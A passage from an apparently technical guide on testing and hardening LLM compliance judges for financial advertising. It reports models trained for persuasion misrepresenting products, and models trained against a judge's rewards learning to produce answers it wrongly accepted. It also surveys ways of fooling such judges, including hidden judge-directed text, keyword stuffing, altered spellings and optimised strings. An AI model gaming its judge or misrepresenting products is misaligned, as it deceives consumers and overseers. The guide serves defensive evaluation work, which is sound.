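Advertisers also want copy that sells, and they trained models to write it before today's LLMs existed. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) surveys earlier systems that learned directly from how often people clicked. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether pressure to sell makes a model less truthful.

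El and Zou trained two small open-weight models to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. GPT-4o mini played twenty buyers with different personalities, who compared two pitches for the same product, and the model being trained learned from the pitch most of them chose. Under a second method, it also learned to predict the buyers' comments. Because they optimised for buyers and not against a compliance judge, their experiment shows the commercial pressure to misrepresent a product but doesn't show evasion of a judge.

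GPT-4o then compared each pitch with the product description and flagged misrepresentation. In one example, a trained model said a watch case was silicone, although the description didn't mention the material. The table shows how often each trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's and how often GPT-4o found misrepresentation.

| Model | Trained on | Comparisons won (%) | Misrepresentation before (%) | Misrepresentation after (%) |
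|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choices | 56.3 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choices and comments | 55.9 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | Choices | 50.1 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | Choices and comments | 50.5 | 0.91 | 1.27 |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The first is Llama's lead over an even split in the first row, and the second is the relative rise in the second row. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, and it comes entirely from one of the three runs in which GPT-4o checked the pitches. In the other two, GPT-4o found exactly the same rate before and after training.

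The evidence is stronger in a second set of experiments, where El and Zou described the buyers by age, income and similar facts. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% when it learned from choices and comments, and all three runs after training had higher rates than any run before training. Across both sets, the average rate rose in all eight comparisons, although several increases were no larger than the variation between runs.

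People agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 pitches, half chosen as misrepresentations and half as sound. This check is too small to rule out that GPT-4o missed many misrepresentations. If it missed them in another 2% of pitches, the true rate would be roughly double the measured one, and checking ten sound-looking pitches would probably not reveal this. There is stronger evidence that training made the pitches more persuasive. When people compared pitches from Llama before and after training, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases.

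*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for writing search advertisements at Baidu, the Chinese search company, that rewards both sales and compliance. One comparison started with a model rewarded only for the length and format of its copy. Adding a reward for predicted conversions raised the share of viewers expected to click and then act from 0.13% to 0.45%, but a combined score for correctness, relevance and compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.66.

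When Wang and colleagues also rewarded variety and that combined score, the score recovered to 0.94, but predicted conversions dropped to 0.18%. Most of the commercial gain disappeared, which suggests that some of it had come from copy the added rewards discouraged.

On the live platform, the final system's conversions were 9% higher than those of the original production model, and 94% of its copy passed the platform's own automated compliance screen, up from 73%. Human raters compared 300 pairs of advertisements for correctness and naturalness, but nobody asked customers what they thought they were being offered.

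## Testing whether a judge can be gamed

No published test of a compliance judge seems to check all three conditions for a successful attack. Sarkar altered promotions but didn't ask consumers what they understood, and EVADE has no plainly worded version of each listing for comparison. A fuller test would have five steps:

1. Collect promotions for which the tester can defend the correct verdict.
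2. Make matched versions of each, changing one thing at a time.
3. Confirm with people that the altered versions still mislead.
4. Run the judge on the originals and the altered versions under the same settings.
5. Report the results separately for each principle and each of the four routes to a false pass.

### Choosing the originals

Published rulings are a good source of test advertisements, because both sides have already argued over what each advertisement meant. In the case behind *POM Wonderful, LLC v. FTC* (2015), a US appeals court decision, the FTC challenged 43 advertisements and other promotional items for pomegranate products. An administrative judge found unsupported disease claims in 19 of them. On review, four of the five FTC commissioners found false or misleading claims in 36. A tester could use the 19 as clearly misleading originals and put the 17 added on review in a borderline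 set.

The judge's training data may include well-known rulings, and the judge may repeat those outcomes instead of assessing the copy, so the test also needs promotions that nobody has ruled on.

The judge must be able to reach the correct verdict from the advertisement and the prompt alone. A test is unfair if the verdict depends on a fact that appears in neither, such as Larkmoor's average rate. The tester has to decide which facts to supply, and supply the same ones with every version of the advertisement.

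### Making matched versions

Each original needs one altered version per route, with the product, the facts and the rest of the copy unchanged. Two further submissions help to explain any change in the verdict. Resubmitting the original shows how often the verdict changes by chance. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length, for example that Larkmoor's app works on tablets, shows whether extra text alone changes the verdict.

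The test also needs versions with a genuine disclosure, which the judge should pass. Without them, a judge that rejects all disclosures would get the best score. The POM case shows the difference between a cosmetic qualification and a real one. Some of the advertisements called the medical studies "promising", "initial" or "preliminary", and the Commission decided that these words didn't neutralise the claims. It said it might have decided differently if the advertisements had stated that the evidence was inconclusive. Likewise, a good judge should flag the version of Larkmoor's advertisement that adds only a general assurance, and pass the version that discloses the average rate, the lending and the 90-day wait.

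### Asking experts whether it still misleads

An expert can sometimes settle the third step by reading the copy. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC treats the wording of an express claim as establishing its meaning. It can often identify an implied claim from the advertisement too, by looking at the whole document, which phrases appear together and the type of transaction. In private lawsuits under the US Lanham Act, a court can presume deception without a survey if a competitor proves that a claim is literally false, according to the law firm Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026).

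Neither approach helps much with Larkmoor, whose sentences are all true. FTC Commissioner Ohlhausen would have found fewer of POM's advertisements misleading. In a published statement, she cited the FTC's established position on advertisements that are so well qualified or contradictory that their meaning is in doubt. The FTC won't find an implied claim in them without outside evidence that the reading is reasonable. Keyword stuffing produces this kind of advertisement because it adds reassuring or cautious statements to copy that suggests otherwise. Expert reading is therefore least reliable for some of the promotions that matter most in the test.

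A panel is still useful for a first pass. Its members should work separately, without knowing which version is the original or what the judge decided. They should write down what they think an ordinary reader would believe before they give a verdict. A tester can also screen panel members, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where outside labellers had to pass a quiz of ten pre-labelled examples. The researchers later reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of them. That agreement shows only that the labellers applied the researchers' criteria consistently. A panel of compliance officers could agree just as closely and still be wrong about what Larkmoor's customers understand.

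For judge-directed text, a panel is usually enough, because it only has to confirm that the added text tells consumers nothing about the product.

### Asking consumers what they understood

A survey can measure the overall impression directly. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), written for American judges, recommends an experiment that randomly assigns people to see either the suspect advertisement or a control version without the suspect material, then asks both groups the same questions. If 40% of the first group and 8% of the control group hold the false belief, the suspect material accounts for the 32-point difference. The 8% may have held the belief already, guessed, or taken a hint from the question.

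Telling people to answer only from the advertisement is a poor substitute for a control group, because they often can't tell where their impressions came from.

Suppose a tester shows each version of Larkmoor's advertisement to 200 people and asks how soon customers get their money back. The control version leaves out the lines about withdrawals. These results are invented:

| Version | Share who believe Larkmoor repays within a few days (%) | Excess over control (points) |
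|---|---|---|
| Control | 15 | – |
| Original | 60 | 45 |
| Compliance statement added | 57 | 42 |
| Genuine disclosure added | 17 | 2 |

With groups of this size, the 42 points have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the stuffed version clearly still misleads. The survey is too small to show whether the added statement helped slightly, but the test doesn't depend on that. The disclosure has corrected this belief, but the tester would need further questions to check what readers believe about the rate and about what Larkmoor does with the money.

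Diamond and colleagues advise making the control as similar as possible to the tested advertisement except for the feature being tested. If the tester wants to know whether readers mistake Larkmoor for a savings account, but the control still contains "a calmer home for your savings", both groups may make the mistake. The difference between them would then understate how much the advertisement misleads. A second control without the slogan would show how much the slogan contributes to the false belief.

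### Wording the questions

An open question, such as "What did the advertisement tell you about getting your money back?", gives respondents few hints, but respondents leave out things that don't come to mind or seem too obvious to mention. A closed question lists the possible answers, which makes responses easier to count but is also more likely to suggest an answer. In a survey that Diamond and colleagues describe, 62% of people picked "to think for themselves" from a list of the most important things for children to learn, but only 5% gave that answer without a list.

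One dispute concerned a shampoo commercial based on tests with more than 900 women. Each woman had tried one brand, but a competitor said the commercial implied they had compared several. A survey about the commercial asked how many different brands each woman had tried and offered "one", "two", "three", "four" and "five or more". Of those who answered, 95% chose two or more. But four of the five options were above one, and the phrase "different brands" suggested a comparison, so the survey may have produced part of the belief it was measuring.

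For Larkmoor, the tester could start with the open question and then ask how long a repayment takes, with answers from "the same day" to "three months or more" and a "don't know" option. Asking the open question first keeps the detailed one from influencing its answer. Showing a random half of respondents the shortest time first, and the rest the longest first, reduces the advantage of the first option. A "don't know" option discourages guessing, although some people with an opinion will choose it to save effort. Yes-or-no questions are riskier, because people tend to agree with whatever they are asked. Diamond and colleagues put the resulting inflation at about 10% across a number of studies.

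At least two people should sort the open answers independently, without knowing which version each respondent saw, because people can interpret the same answers differently. In a case over an orange juice commercial, the plaintiff's expert counted 43% of respondents as thinking the juice was fresh-squeezed, but the court read the same answers and counted no more than 15%. If the model being tested as a judge sorts the answers, its mistakes could enter the data meant to expose them.

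### How far surveys count as evidence

American courts once doubted whether surveys were admissible. Federal and state courts now accept them in deceptive advertising cases, among others, but examine the method closely. According to Diamond and colleagues, courts have excluded or heavily discounted surveys that were used to support causal claims but lacked a control group.

The FTC doesn't generally require a survey, but promises to consider any outside evidence carefully. It also judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. For Larkmoor, that means surveying the savers or crypto buyers its advertisement targets. A UK tester can use the same methods, but the American case law doesn't settle what share of readers an advertisement would have to mislead to break a UK rule.

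Surveys on this scale are expensive. Testing 59 promotions in three versions, with 200 people per version, takes 35,400 responses for a single route. A cheaper plan is to have a panel review every altered promotion, then survey people about a random sample of them and about every case the panel disagreed on. The random sample shows how often the panel is wrong overall, which can't be learned by surveying only the cases it disagreed on.

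### Simulated consumers

Another way to save money is to use language models in place of consumers. Research Live's *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study* describes work by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about personal care products. The models answered in words, and the researchers converted the answers into ratings by comparing their meaning with points on a scale. The ratings were close to those people gave. But the surveys measured whether people intended to buy a product, and a model could predict that well yet fail to predict what a misleading advertisement leads people to believe.

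In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) suggest using simulated respondents to find ambiguous questions and decide whether a human survey is worth running, but not as evidence. They also say it isn't clear whether simulated answers preserve, distort or amplify the biases in the underlying human data. All three consult on surveys for court cases, and their firm sells that expertise, so they have an interest in keeping human surveys, but their caution seems justified here.

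Matched comparisons can also mislead testers. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that when a simulated subject isn't told an experiment's design, changing the treatment also changes things that should stay constant. Adding a cautious sentence to Larkmoor's advertisement might lead a model to simulate a more experienced investor. The model would then report less confusion even if the sentence helped no real customer, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the sentence had fixed the advertisement.

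Simulated consumers may also make the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose the judge passes the stuffed advertisement because it takes "Our clients can absorb a total loss" at face value, and a simulated consumer from the same model family does too. The tester would record that the advertisement no longer misleads and count the judge's false pass as correct, which would hide the kind of failure the test was designed to find.

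A model from another family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. All models also read differently from people. A language model receives the whole text, including the small print, but the FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline because reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline.

Anyone who wants to use simulated consumers should first check them against surveys of real ones. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (Yeykelis et al., 2024) did this for marketing research by giving 19,447 simulated participants the materials from 45 published studies and comparing the results with the originals. A similar check for compliance judges would use misleading and corrected advertisements that had already been tested on real consumers, preferably unpublished so that the models can't have learned the results. Until someone shows that simulated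 consumers can tell the misleading advertisements from the corrected ones, they are suitable for drafting questions but not for confirming that an altered promotion still misleads.

### Comparing verdicts in pairs

Once people have confirmed the labels, the tester can compare the judge's verdicts on each original and its matched version. The invented results below cover one principle and one route, with 120 misleading originals and 120 compliant ones.

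| Original and matched version | Passed both | Passed, then flagged | Flagged, then passed | Flagged both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading; still misleading after alteration | 6 | 6 | 24 | 84 |
| Misleading; corrected by a genuine disclosure | 11 | 1 | 79 | 29 |
| Compliant; still compliant after alteration | 100 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In the first row, false passes rise from 12 (10%) to 30 (25%). The judge flagged 108 of these originals, and 24 of them passed after alteration, so the attack succeeded 22% of the time.

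McNemar's test, which Sarkar used for paired comparisons, shows whether chance could explain the rise. It ignores the 90 promotions whose verdict stayed the same. If the alteration had no effect, each of the 30 changed verdicts would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 is

*p* = 2 × Σ C(30, *k*) / 2³⁰, for *k* from 0 to 6

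where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 30. This comes to about 0.0014, so chance is a poor explanation.

The second row tests whether the judge can recognise a real correction. The judge still flags 30 of the 120 corrected promotions, a false-alarm rate of 25%. A judge that ignored every disclosure might do very well on the first row, but in the second row it would still flag all 108 promotions it had flagged before they were corrected. In the third row, false alarms rise from 10 to 16, but the same test gives *p* = 0.18, so this could easily be chance.

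McNemar's test detects a net shift in one direction, but a seller can also exploit changes that cancel out. If 24 promotions changed from flagged to passed and 24 changed the other way, *p* would be 1, yet a seller could still submit both versions of each promotion and use whichever passed. The unchanged resubmissions show how many of those changes would have happened anyway.

Results should be reported separately for each principle and route. Sarkar recommends reporting the deception rate for each principle. In Principle-Bench, the main judge probably got 16 of the 28 stuffed promotions right (57%), but that figure combines a good result on "fair, clear and not misleading" with a poor one on the Consumer Duty. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the financial consultancy Prometeia, also recommends reporting each category and the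 worst failures, because averages can hide rare but severe ones.

But more categories mean more chances of a false discovery. Two principles and four routes give eight tests. If no alteration had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 34%, assuming the tests are independent. A simple remedy is to divide the cut-off by eight, which gives 0.00625, and the 24-to-6 result would still be significant at that level.

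### How many promotions are enough

Suppose that a judge makes no false passes in a test. Its true rate might still be above zero, because the test might have missed the cases that fool it. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false pass in *n* independent promotions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the tester needs enough promotions to bring that chance down to 5% or less:

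- For a rate below 5%, 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485, so the test needs 59 promotions.
- For a rate below 1%, 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495, so it needs 299.

A single false pass raises the number of promotions needed to support the 5% claim from 59 to 93. The tester should set the number in advance, because adding promotions until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high. Small tests support only weak claims. Even if all 15 or so stuffed Consumer Duty promotions had been misleading and Sarkar's judge had caught every one, the result would have ruled out only false-pass rates above 18%.

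The promotions must be independent. Fifty-nine rewrites of Larkmoor's advertisement all omit the same facts, so for this purpose they are closer to one promotion than to 59. But each original can be used once for each route. Claiming a rate below 5% for two principles and four routes therefore requires 118 originals and 472 altered versions, and claiming a rate below 1% requires 598 originals and 2,392 altered versions.

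These figures assume one submission per promotion. If a platform lets sellers submit each promotion up to ten times, each test item should allow up to ten attempts and count as a failure if any misleading version passes. Fifty-nine items would then need up to 590 judgments, but the test would reflect the conditions sellers face.

### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

A test set loses value as people use it. Whoever runs the judge will adjust the prompt, examples and threshold after each failure, until the judge handles the promotions in the set well but not necessarily others like them. If the set is public, its contents may also end up in a later model's training data. Meanwhile, sellers find new wording that the set doesn't include.

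The model behind the judge may also change. Payzun and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the model or prompt changes, using cases the system previously handled correctly, known failures and high-risk situations. An old test set is still useful because it can show that a new version has brought back an old fault.

Good results on ordinary cases may not carry over to manipulated ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that safety judges, which had agreed closely with people in earlier tests, did little better than chance on answers produced by attacks. In one set of results, the judge's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so moving the threshold didn't help either.

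In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. The tester has to state what the attacker can see (only the verdict, or also the score and the reason), whether the attacker knows the judge's prompt, and how many attempts are allowed. Success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts are more informative than a single rate, because they show how quickly the attacker's success rises with more attempts. People must check the final versions of the copy, since some will have passed because they were no longer misleading. A failed attack shows only that this attacker did not get past the judge within those limits.

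The tester should also check altered promotions with a second judge from another model family, whose verdicts the attacker can't use. If the first judge passes an altered promotion but the second flags it, and people confirm that it misleads, the alteration probably exploited a weakness specific to the first judge. If both pass it, the promotion may have improved or the judges may share a weakness, and only people can determine which.

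LLM judges can share blind spots, and this happens often enough to matter. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges assessed 51 to 59% of answers correctly overall, but only 17 to 30% of the answers that every other judge got wrong. On some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A second judge can therefore help explain a false pass, but its agreement doesn't show that the first verdict was correct.

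Some manipulations should be kept out of development and used only for testing, and they should differ in kind from the ones used to develop the judge. If the operator has improved a judge using misspellings and inserted compliance statements, another hundred misspellings would show little about how it handles implied claims. A group that didn't work on the judge could write the test set and release only the overall results. Once the operator has studied the individual failures, that set becomes part of the ordinary tests, and the group has to write a new one.

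## Making the judge harder to game

An operator can clean a promotion before the model reads it, change how the model reads it, or change how the system uses the model's score. Most of these defences address only one or two of the four routes to a false pass. For example, a filter that catches instructions addressed to the judge won't catch "Our clients can absorb a total loss", because that is ordinary English on a relevant subject.

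### Cleaning the promotion

The judge should see a promotion as consumers see it. The operator can load the page or post, take an image of it, and extract the text from the image along with its size and position. The operator withholds from the judge any sentences that are in the page's code but not in the image, and a member of staff investigates why they are there. Text written for the judge and hidden from consumers, such as the text Unit 42 found, then gives the advertiser no advantage. The image also provides the information that the Apple decision depended on. A program can check part of this information. For example, if risk wording must be at least as large as the predominant type, the program can compare the two sizes.

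This step takes more work than it may appear to, because the operator has to load each promotion on several screen sizes and transcribe any video. Models that read images also make mistakes, and text in plain view still reaches the judge. The argument for the step is based on how regulators assess advertisements, not on a measured fall in false passes.

The operator can also correct altered spellings and replace symbols with their names. "We garantee your savings" becomes "We guarantee your savings", and the padlock beside "Your savings" becomes "picture of a padlock". Deleting the padlock would remove the implied claim that the savings are secure. The judge should also receive the original text, because automatic correction will sometimes change a brand name into a word that reads as a promise.

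Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment on ten moderation judges in which symbols that broke up words, and so changed how the models divided the text into tokens, reduced detection of harmful content by 12% on average. One judge's detection rate fell from 71.9% to 3.5%. Normalising the text would probably help less with advertising, since hidden or deformed text caused few of GPT-4o's errors in EVADE.

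Cleaning also helps some models more than others. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for short strings that made judges accept a wrong answer as matching a reference answer. They then excluded every string that contained an unusual symbol, a formatting marker or a word about the verdict, as a perfect filter would. The success rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% against Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% against Qwen3-30B, because everyday words also worked on that model.

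In that test the string replaced the whole answer, but no advertiser could replace a whole advertisement with such a string. When Li, Wu and Liu added them to a complete but wrong answer, the strings fooled the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23% of the time.

### Eight defences against judge-directed text

The RobustJudge experiments compared eight defences on machine translation. (The current paper lists eight defences and 13 models. Al Masoud and colleagues give seven and 12, probably from an earlier version.) For the three defences that detect attacks, "normal behaviour kept" in the table is the share of harmless texts that the detector lets through. For the other five, it is a measure of how little the defence changes the judge's scores on harmless texts. The first row is calculated from the reductions that Li and colleagues report.

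| Defence | Attacks that still succeed (%) | Normal behaviour kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 100 |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7 | 43.3 |
| Perplexity filter, passage by passage | 21.7 | 40.0 |
| Detection by a second model | 27.3 | 66.7 |
| Altered tokenisation | 16.8 | 29.7 |
| Markers around the submission | 61.1 | 93.4 |
| Instructions repeated after the submission | 63.8 | 92.2 |
| Warning in the instructions | 61.8 | 93.0 |
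| Structured format | 59.8 | 84.1 |

Altered tokenisation stopped the most attacks. It splits words into different tokens from those the model usually processes, which disrupts inserted text but also makes all other text harder to process. The model keeps less than a third of its normal behaviour. That is too great a loss for the added protection, because a compliance judge may have to notice a single word such as "guaranteed".

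A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish produced by an optimising program can score a million or more, but the strings that Li, Wu and Liu found score between 1 and 100, like normal prose. Al Masoud and colleagues report that in another experiment, on instructions optimised to read naturally, perplexity filters and a related check missed between 40 and 100% of attacks. Stuffed compliance statements are fluent too, so a perplexity filter has no reason to block them.

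The second-model detector uses another LLM to check whether the submission contains an attack, which takes one extra call. It roughly halved the attacks' success rate but rejected a third of harmless texts. If those rates held for advertising and 40 of 1,000 promotions contained judge-directed text, the detector would prevent about 13 successful attacks and hold back 320 honest promotions.

Li and colleagues rank eight defences by averaging the share of attacks that succeed and the share of normal behaviour lost, so lower scores are better. The second-model detector has the best score of the eight, at 30.3%, but an undefended judge would score 29.9% because it loses no normal behaviour. If the two losses matter equally, none of the defences is better than having no defence. The detector becomes the better choice once the operator gives successful attacks slightly more weight, but the rates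 also varied a great deal between languages. Li and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the defence, who would presumably succeed more often.

### Separating data from instructions

Three of the defences in the table only change the prompt. The operator can put markers around the submission, repeat the judge's instructions after it, or warn the judge that the submission may contain instructions to ignore. Attacks succeeded slightly more often with each of these than with no defence, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The structured format keeps trusted and untrusted text in separate fields and removes reserved markers from the submission. It cut the success rate by 6.5 points from its own baseline of 66.3%. Li and colleagues adapted this method to work without changing the judge model, which may have weakened it.

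Marking the promotion as data is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but these results give no reason to rely on it. It also doesn't address keyword stuffing, because a judge can attribute a claim to the seller and still treat it as true.

A more useful label might describe how far to trust the text as well as where it came from. The operator could state in the prompt that the promotion contains a seller's unverified statements, and that a seller's statement about customers or internal checks is not evidence of its own truth. Facts the operator has confirmed would go in a separate field. This would address the reason Sarkar gives for why stuffing worked. The confirmed facts have to be right, though, because an incorrect register entry readily misled the judges in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

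### The wording of the prompt

The rest of the prompt also affects how easily text can sway a judge. Li and colleagues gave judges a good translation and a manipulated poor one, and counted how often they failed to choose the good one. The table shows failure rates for three of the models, averaged over three attacks, under three published templates and one the researchers built.

| Judge | Vanilla (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Google Vertex (%) | Built for robustness (%) |
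|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3 | 61.7 | 44.3 | 17.5 |

The Arena-Hard template worked best for OpenChat but worst for Mistral. Under one attack, switching Mistral from the Vanilla template to Arena-Hard raised its failure rate from 37.5% to 96.25%.

To build the fourth template, Li and colleagues divided prompts into six parts: the judge's role, the task, an instruction for the judge to write its own answer first, the criteria, a request for an explanation, and the answer format. Starting from Arena-Hard, they varied one part at a time, kept whichever version failed least, and went through the parts three times. They tuned it using one attack, one pair of languages and OpenChat as the judge. The template also helped Qwen and Mistral and held up against two further attacks. They conclude that it consistently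 beats existing templates, but two existing templates did better on OpenChat, the model they had tuned it for.

An operator has to test the exact combination of prompt and model it will use, and should control who can edit the prompt. Al Masoud and colleagues describe work by Ding and others (2026) in which small changes to a judge's written criteria reduced its accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, while its results on the usual validation cases stayed good. Independent evaluators rated the biased criteria more highly than the originals. A firm that keeps rewording its own compliance judge's criteria until its advertisements pass could unintentionally make the judge less accurate in the same way.

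### Judging the impression before the disclosures

A judge that searches the copy for evidence of compliance will find whatever the seller has put there. Instead, a first request can have the model describe the impression the promotion gives readers, before it sees the rule or any exemplars. A second request can have it assess how far the disclosures correct that impression, and a third can have it apply the rule. This design is meant to counter keyword stuffing and implied claims.

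Take Larkmoor's advertisement with the inserted compliance statement. The model first lists what each line states and what it implies, quoting the words responsible.

| Words | Stated | Implied |
|---|---|---|
| "a calmer home for your savings" | Nothing that anyone could check | This is a low-risk place for savings |
| "Today's rate is 9% a year" | The rate is 9% today | Savers can expect to earn about 9% |
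| "Ask for your money back in the app whenever you like" | Customers may ask at any time | They get the money soon after asking |
| "Thousands of people already have" | Thousands have asked | Thousands got their money without trouble |
| "Our clients can absorb a total loss" | Clients could bear a total loss | Larkmoor has checked that they could |
| "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest" | Customers could lose everything | – |

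The model then writes down the likely overall impression in a sentence, such as "This is a savings product that pays 9% and returns money on request." After that, it considers the disclosures.

The risk warning comes last, but readers can see it if it is in the same type as the rest of the advertisement. However, the warning contradicts the main claim without explaining it. The inserted sentence is an unsupported assurance, not a disclosure, so the judge gives it no weight. The judge flags the advertisement because it still leaves a misleading impression despite its disclosures.

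The same procedure should pass Larkmoor's honest rewrite, which explains the rate, the lending and the wait for repayment beside the claims. The rewrite also drops the word "savings", so the model would write down a different impression.

This proposal is based on reasoning, and the experiments described so far support only parts of it. Yang and colleagues' template helped a small model with Chinese product listings. Kim and colleagues found more violations in images by splitting rules into small statements. Neither experiment tested promotions altered to deceive the judge.

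By contrast, Liu and Gao's model approved more flawed code after working through a checklist of obligations, perhaps because it counted each completed item as an obligation met. The Larkmoor procedure lists the seller's claims, not the seller's obligations, and the final decision depends on the impression the ad gives rather than the number of items ticked. This may avoid the problem, but only a test could show whether it does.

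The procedure needs three model calls, while a simple judge needs one. It will probably also raise more false alarms, because a model that has to list implied claims may include some that no reader would infer. Requiring a quotation for each claim makes these easier to spot, and the operator can check a sample of the listed claims against consumer survey responses.

### Training on manipulated examples

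Another approach is to train the judge on examples of the tricks it should resist. General training in judging doesn't seem to be enough, since attacks in the RobustJudge experiments succeeded about 76% of the time against both general-purpose models and models trained as judges.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that check an answer against a reference. Many accepted replies that contained no answer, such as a punctuation mark or the opening words of a solution. To fix this, the researchers took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 training examples, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, and kept only its first sentence. They labelled all these sentences as wrong because they announce a solution without giving one. They then trained two models on the combined 180,000 examples and tested them on replies with no answer that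 weren't in the training data.

On one collection of general-knowledge questions, three such replies each fooled a model trained on the original 160,000 examples about 11% of the time, but fooled the new model of the same size at most 2.9% of the time. The new model also agreed with human verdicts on 500 ordinary answers with a kappa of 0.90, so it was not simply rejecting everything.

Li, Wu and Liu later found new strings by searching other models. For between 2 and 10% of wrong answers, at least one of these strings got the answer past the smaller of Zhao and colleagues' judges. They also trained judges and found that testing a judge on strings like those it was trained on can be misleading. Before training, strings in their own collection fooled Omni-Judge 99.1% of the time, and strings from unrelated models fooled it 30.4% of the time. After training on an ordinary sample of the collection,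 strings from the collection no longer fooled it, but strings from unrelated models still did 32.3% of the time. Training on a sample balanced across nine kinds of manipulation reduced that rate to 10.0%. For this judge, the range of manipulations mattered more than the number of examples, but for Qwen3-30B an ordinary sample worked as well as a balanced one.

Training can also protect a judge whose verdicts serve as a reward, as when a firm trains a copywriting model on compliance scores. Li, Wu and Liu trained models to solve maths problems, using Qwen3-30B's verdicts as the reward. In 5 of 10 runs on one set of problems and 3 of 10 on another, the model ended up producing answers that the judge wrongly accepted. This happened in none of the 20 runs with a judge that had received the extra training.

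Unlike these judges, a compliance judge has no reference answer to compare with. For promotions, the closest equivalent would be matched versions of the same advertisement. Larkmoor's advertisement with an empty assurance would be labelled a breach, and the same advertisement with a proper disclosure would be labelled compliant. Without the compliant versions, the judge might learn to flag anything that sounds like a disclosure. The set would be expensive because it would need to cover all four routes and people would have to confirm the labels. The operator also has to keep sellers from influencing the labels. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment by Tong and others (2025) in which corrupting 1% of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's scores.

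### Calibration and exact reasons

Calibration changes what a score means without changing how the judge reads the promotion. The logistic curve that Sarkar fitted to 20 labelled promotions, a method called Platt scaling, is

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*aŝ* + *b*)))

where *ŝ* is the raw score, *s* is the calibrated probability of compliance, and the labelled promotions determine *a* and *b*. Suppose *a* is 8 and *b* is −6. A raw score of 0.75 then becomes 0.50, a score of 0.60 becomes 0.23, and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.77. If a stuffed sentence lifts Larkmoor's raw score from 0.60 to 0.90, calibration faithfully turns the increase into a pass.

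When *a* is positive, the curve keeps the judge's ranking of promotions the same, so it can correct only verdicts that a different threshold would also correct.

Twenty examples can also be too few to fit the curve. One of the embedding methods gave every original promotion a raw score between 0.476 and 0.522, and the fit produced an *a* of about −773. A negative *a* reverses the ranking, and one this large makes the probability change sharply when raw scores differ only in the third decimal place.

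Sarkar also proposes a replacement for the judge's written reasons, called CECA (Calibrated Exemplar-Cluster Assessment). It uses exemplars grouped by concept, such as fairness of fees or capacity for loss. For a promotion *x* and a concept *c*, the score is

ρ(*c*, *x*) = σ(*G* − *B*)

where *G* is the average similarity between the promotion and the good exemplars, *B* is the average similarity to the bad ones, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If *G* is 0.62 and *B* is 0.50, the concept's score is σ(0.12), or 0.53. The score for the whole principle is a weighted average over the concepts:

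*ŝ* = Σ *w*ᵢ ρ(*c*ᵢ, *x*) / Σ *w*ᵢ

Platt scaling then converts *ŝ* into a probability. Because the result depends only on these formulas, anyone can delete one exemplar, recalculate, and see how much it contributed. If deleting "Client can absorb a total loss" lowered the probability for Larkmoor's stuffed advertisement from 0.58 to 0.49, a compliance officer would know that the advertisement would not have exceeded a threshold of 0.5 without that exemplar.

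In a version of CECA that counted phrases, deleting the most influential exemplar changed the score ten times as much as deleting a random one, but it changed the verdict in only 4% of cases. In a version based on embeddings, the verdict never changed. A more serious problem is that CECA explains its decisions exactly but makes poor ones. Its accuracy on the original promotions was between 0.50 and 0.54, close to guessing. It also can't explain the LLM judge's decisions, because the judge doesn't use CECA's formulas.

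Averaging limits how much any one exemplar can affect a concept's score. With ten good exemplars, shifting the embedding of one by 0.2 changes the score by at most 0.005. This protects against a badly chosen exemplar, but not against a seller's edits to the promotion, which change its similarity to every exemplar at once.

### How a first check can shut out the judge

A cascade saves money by sending only uncertain cases to the LLM judge. In Sarkar's version, the phrase-counting method scored each promotion first. If the score fell between 0.4 and 0.6, the judge decided. Otherwise, the phrase-counting verdict stood.

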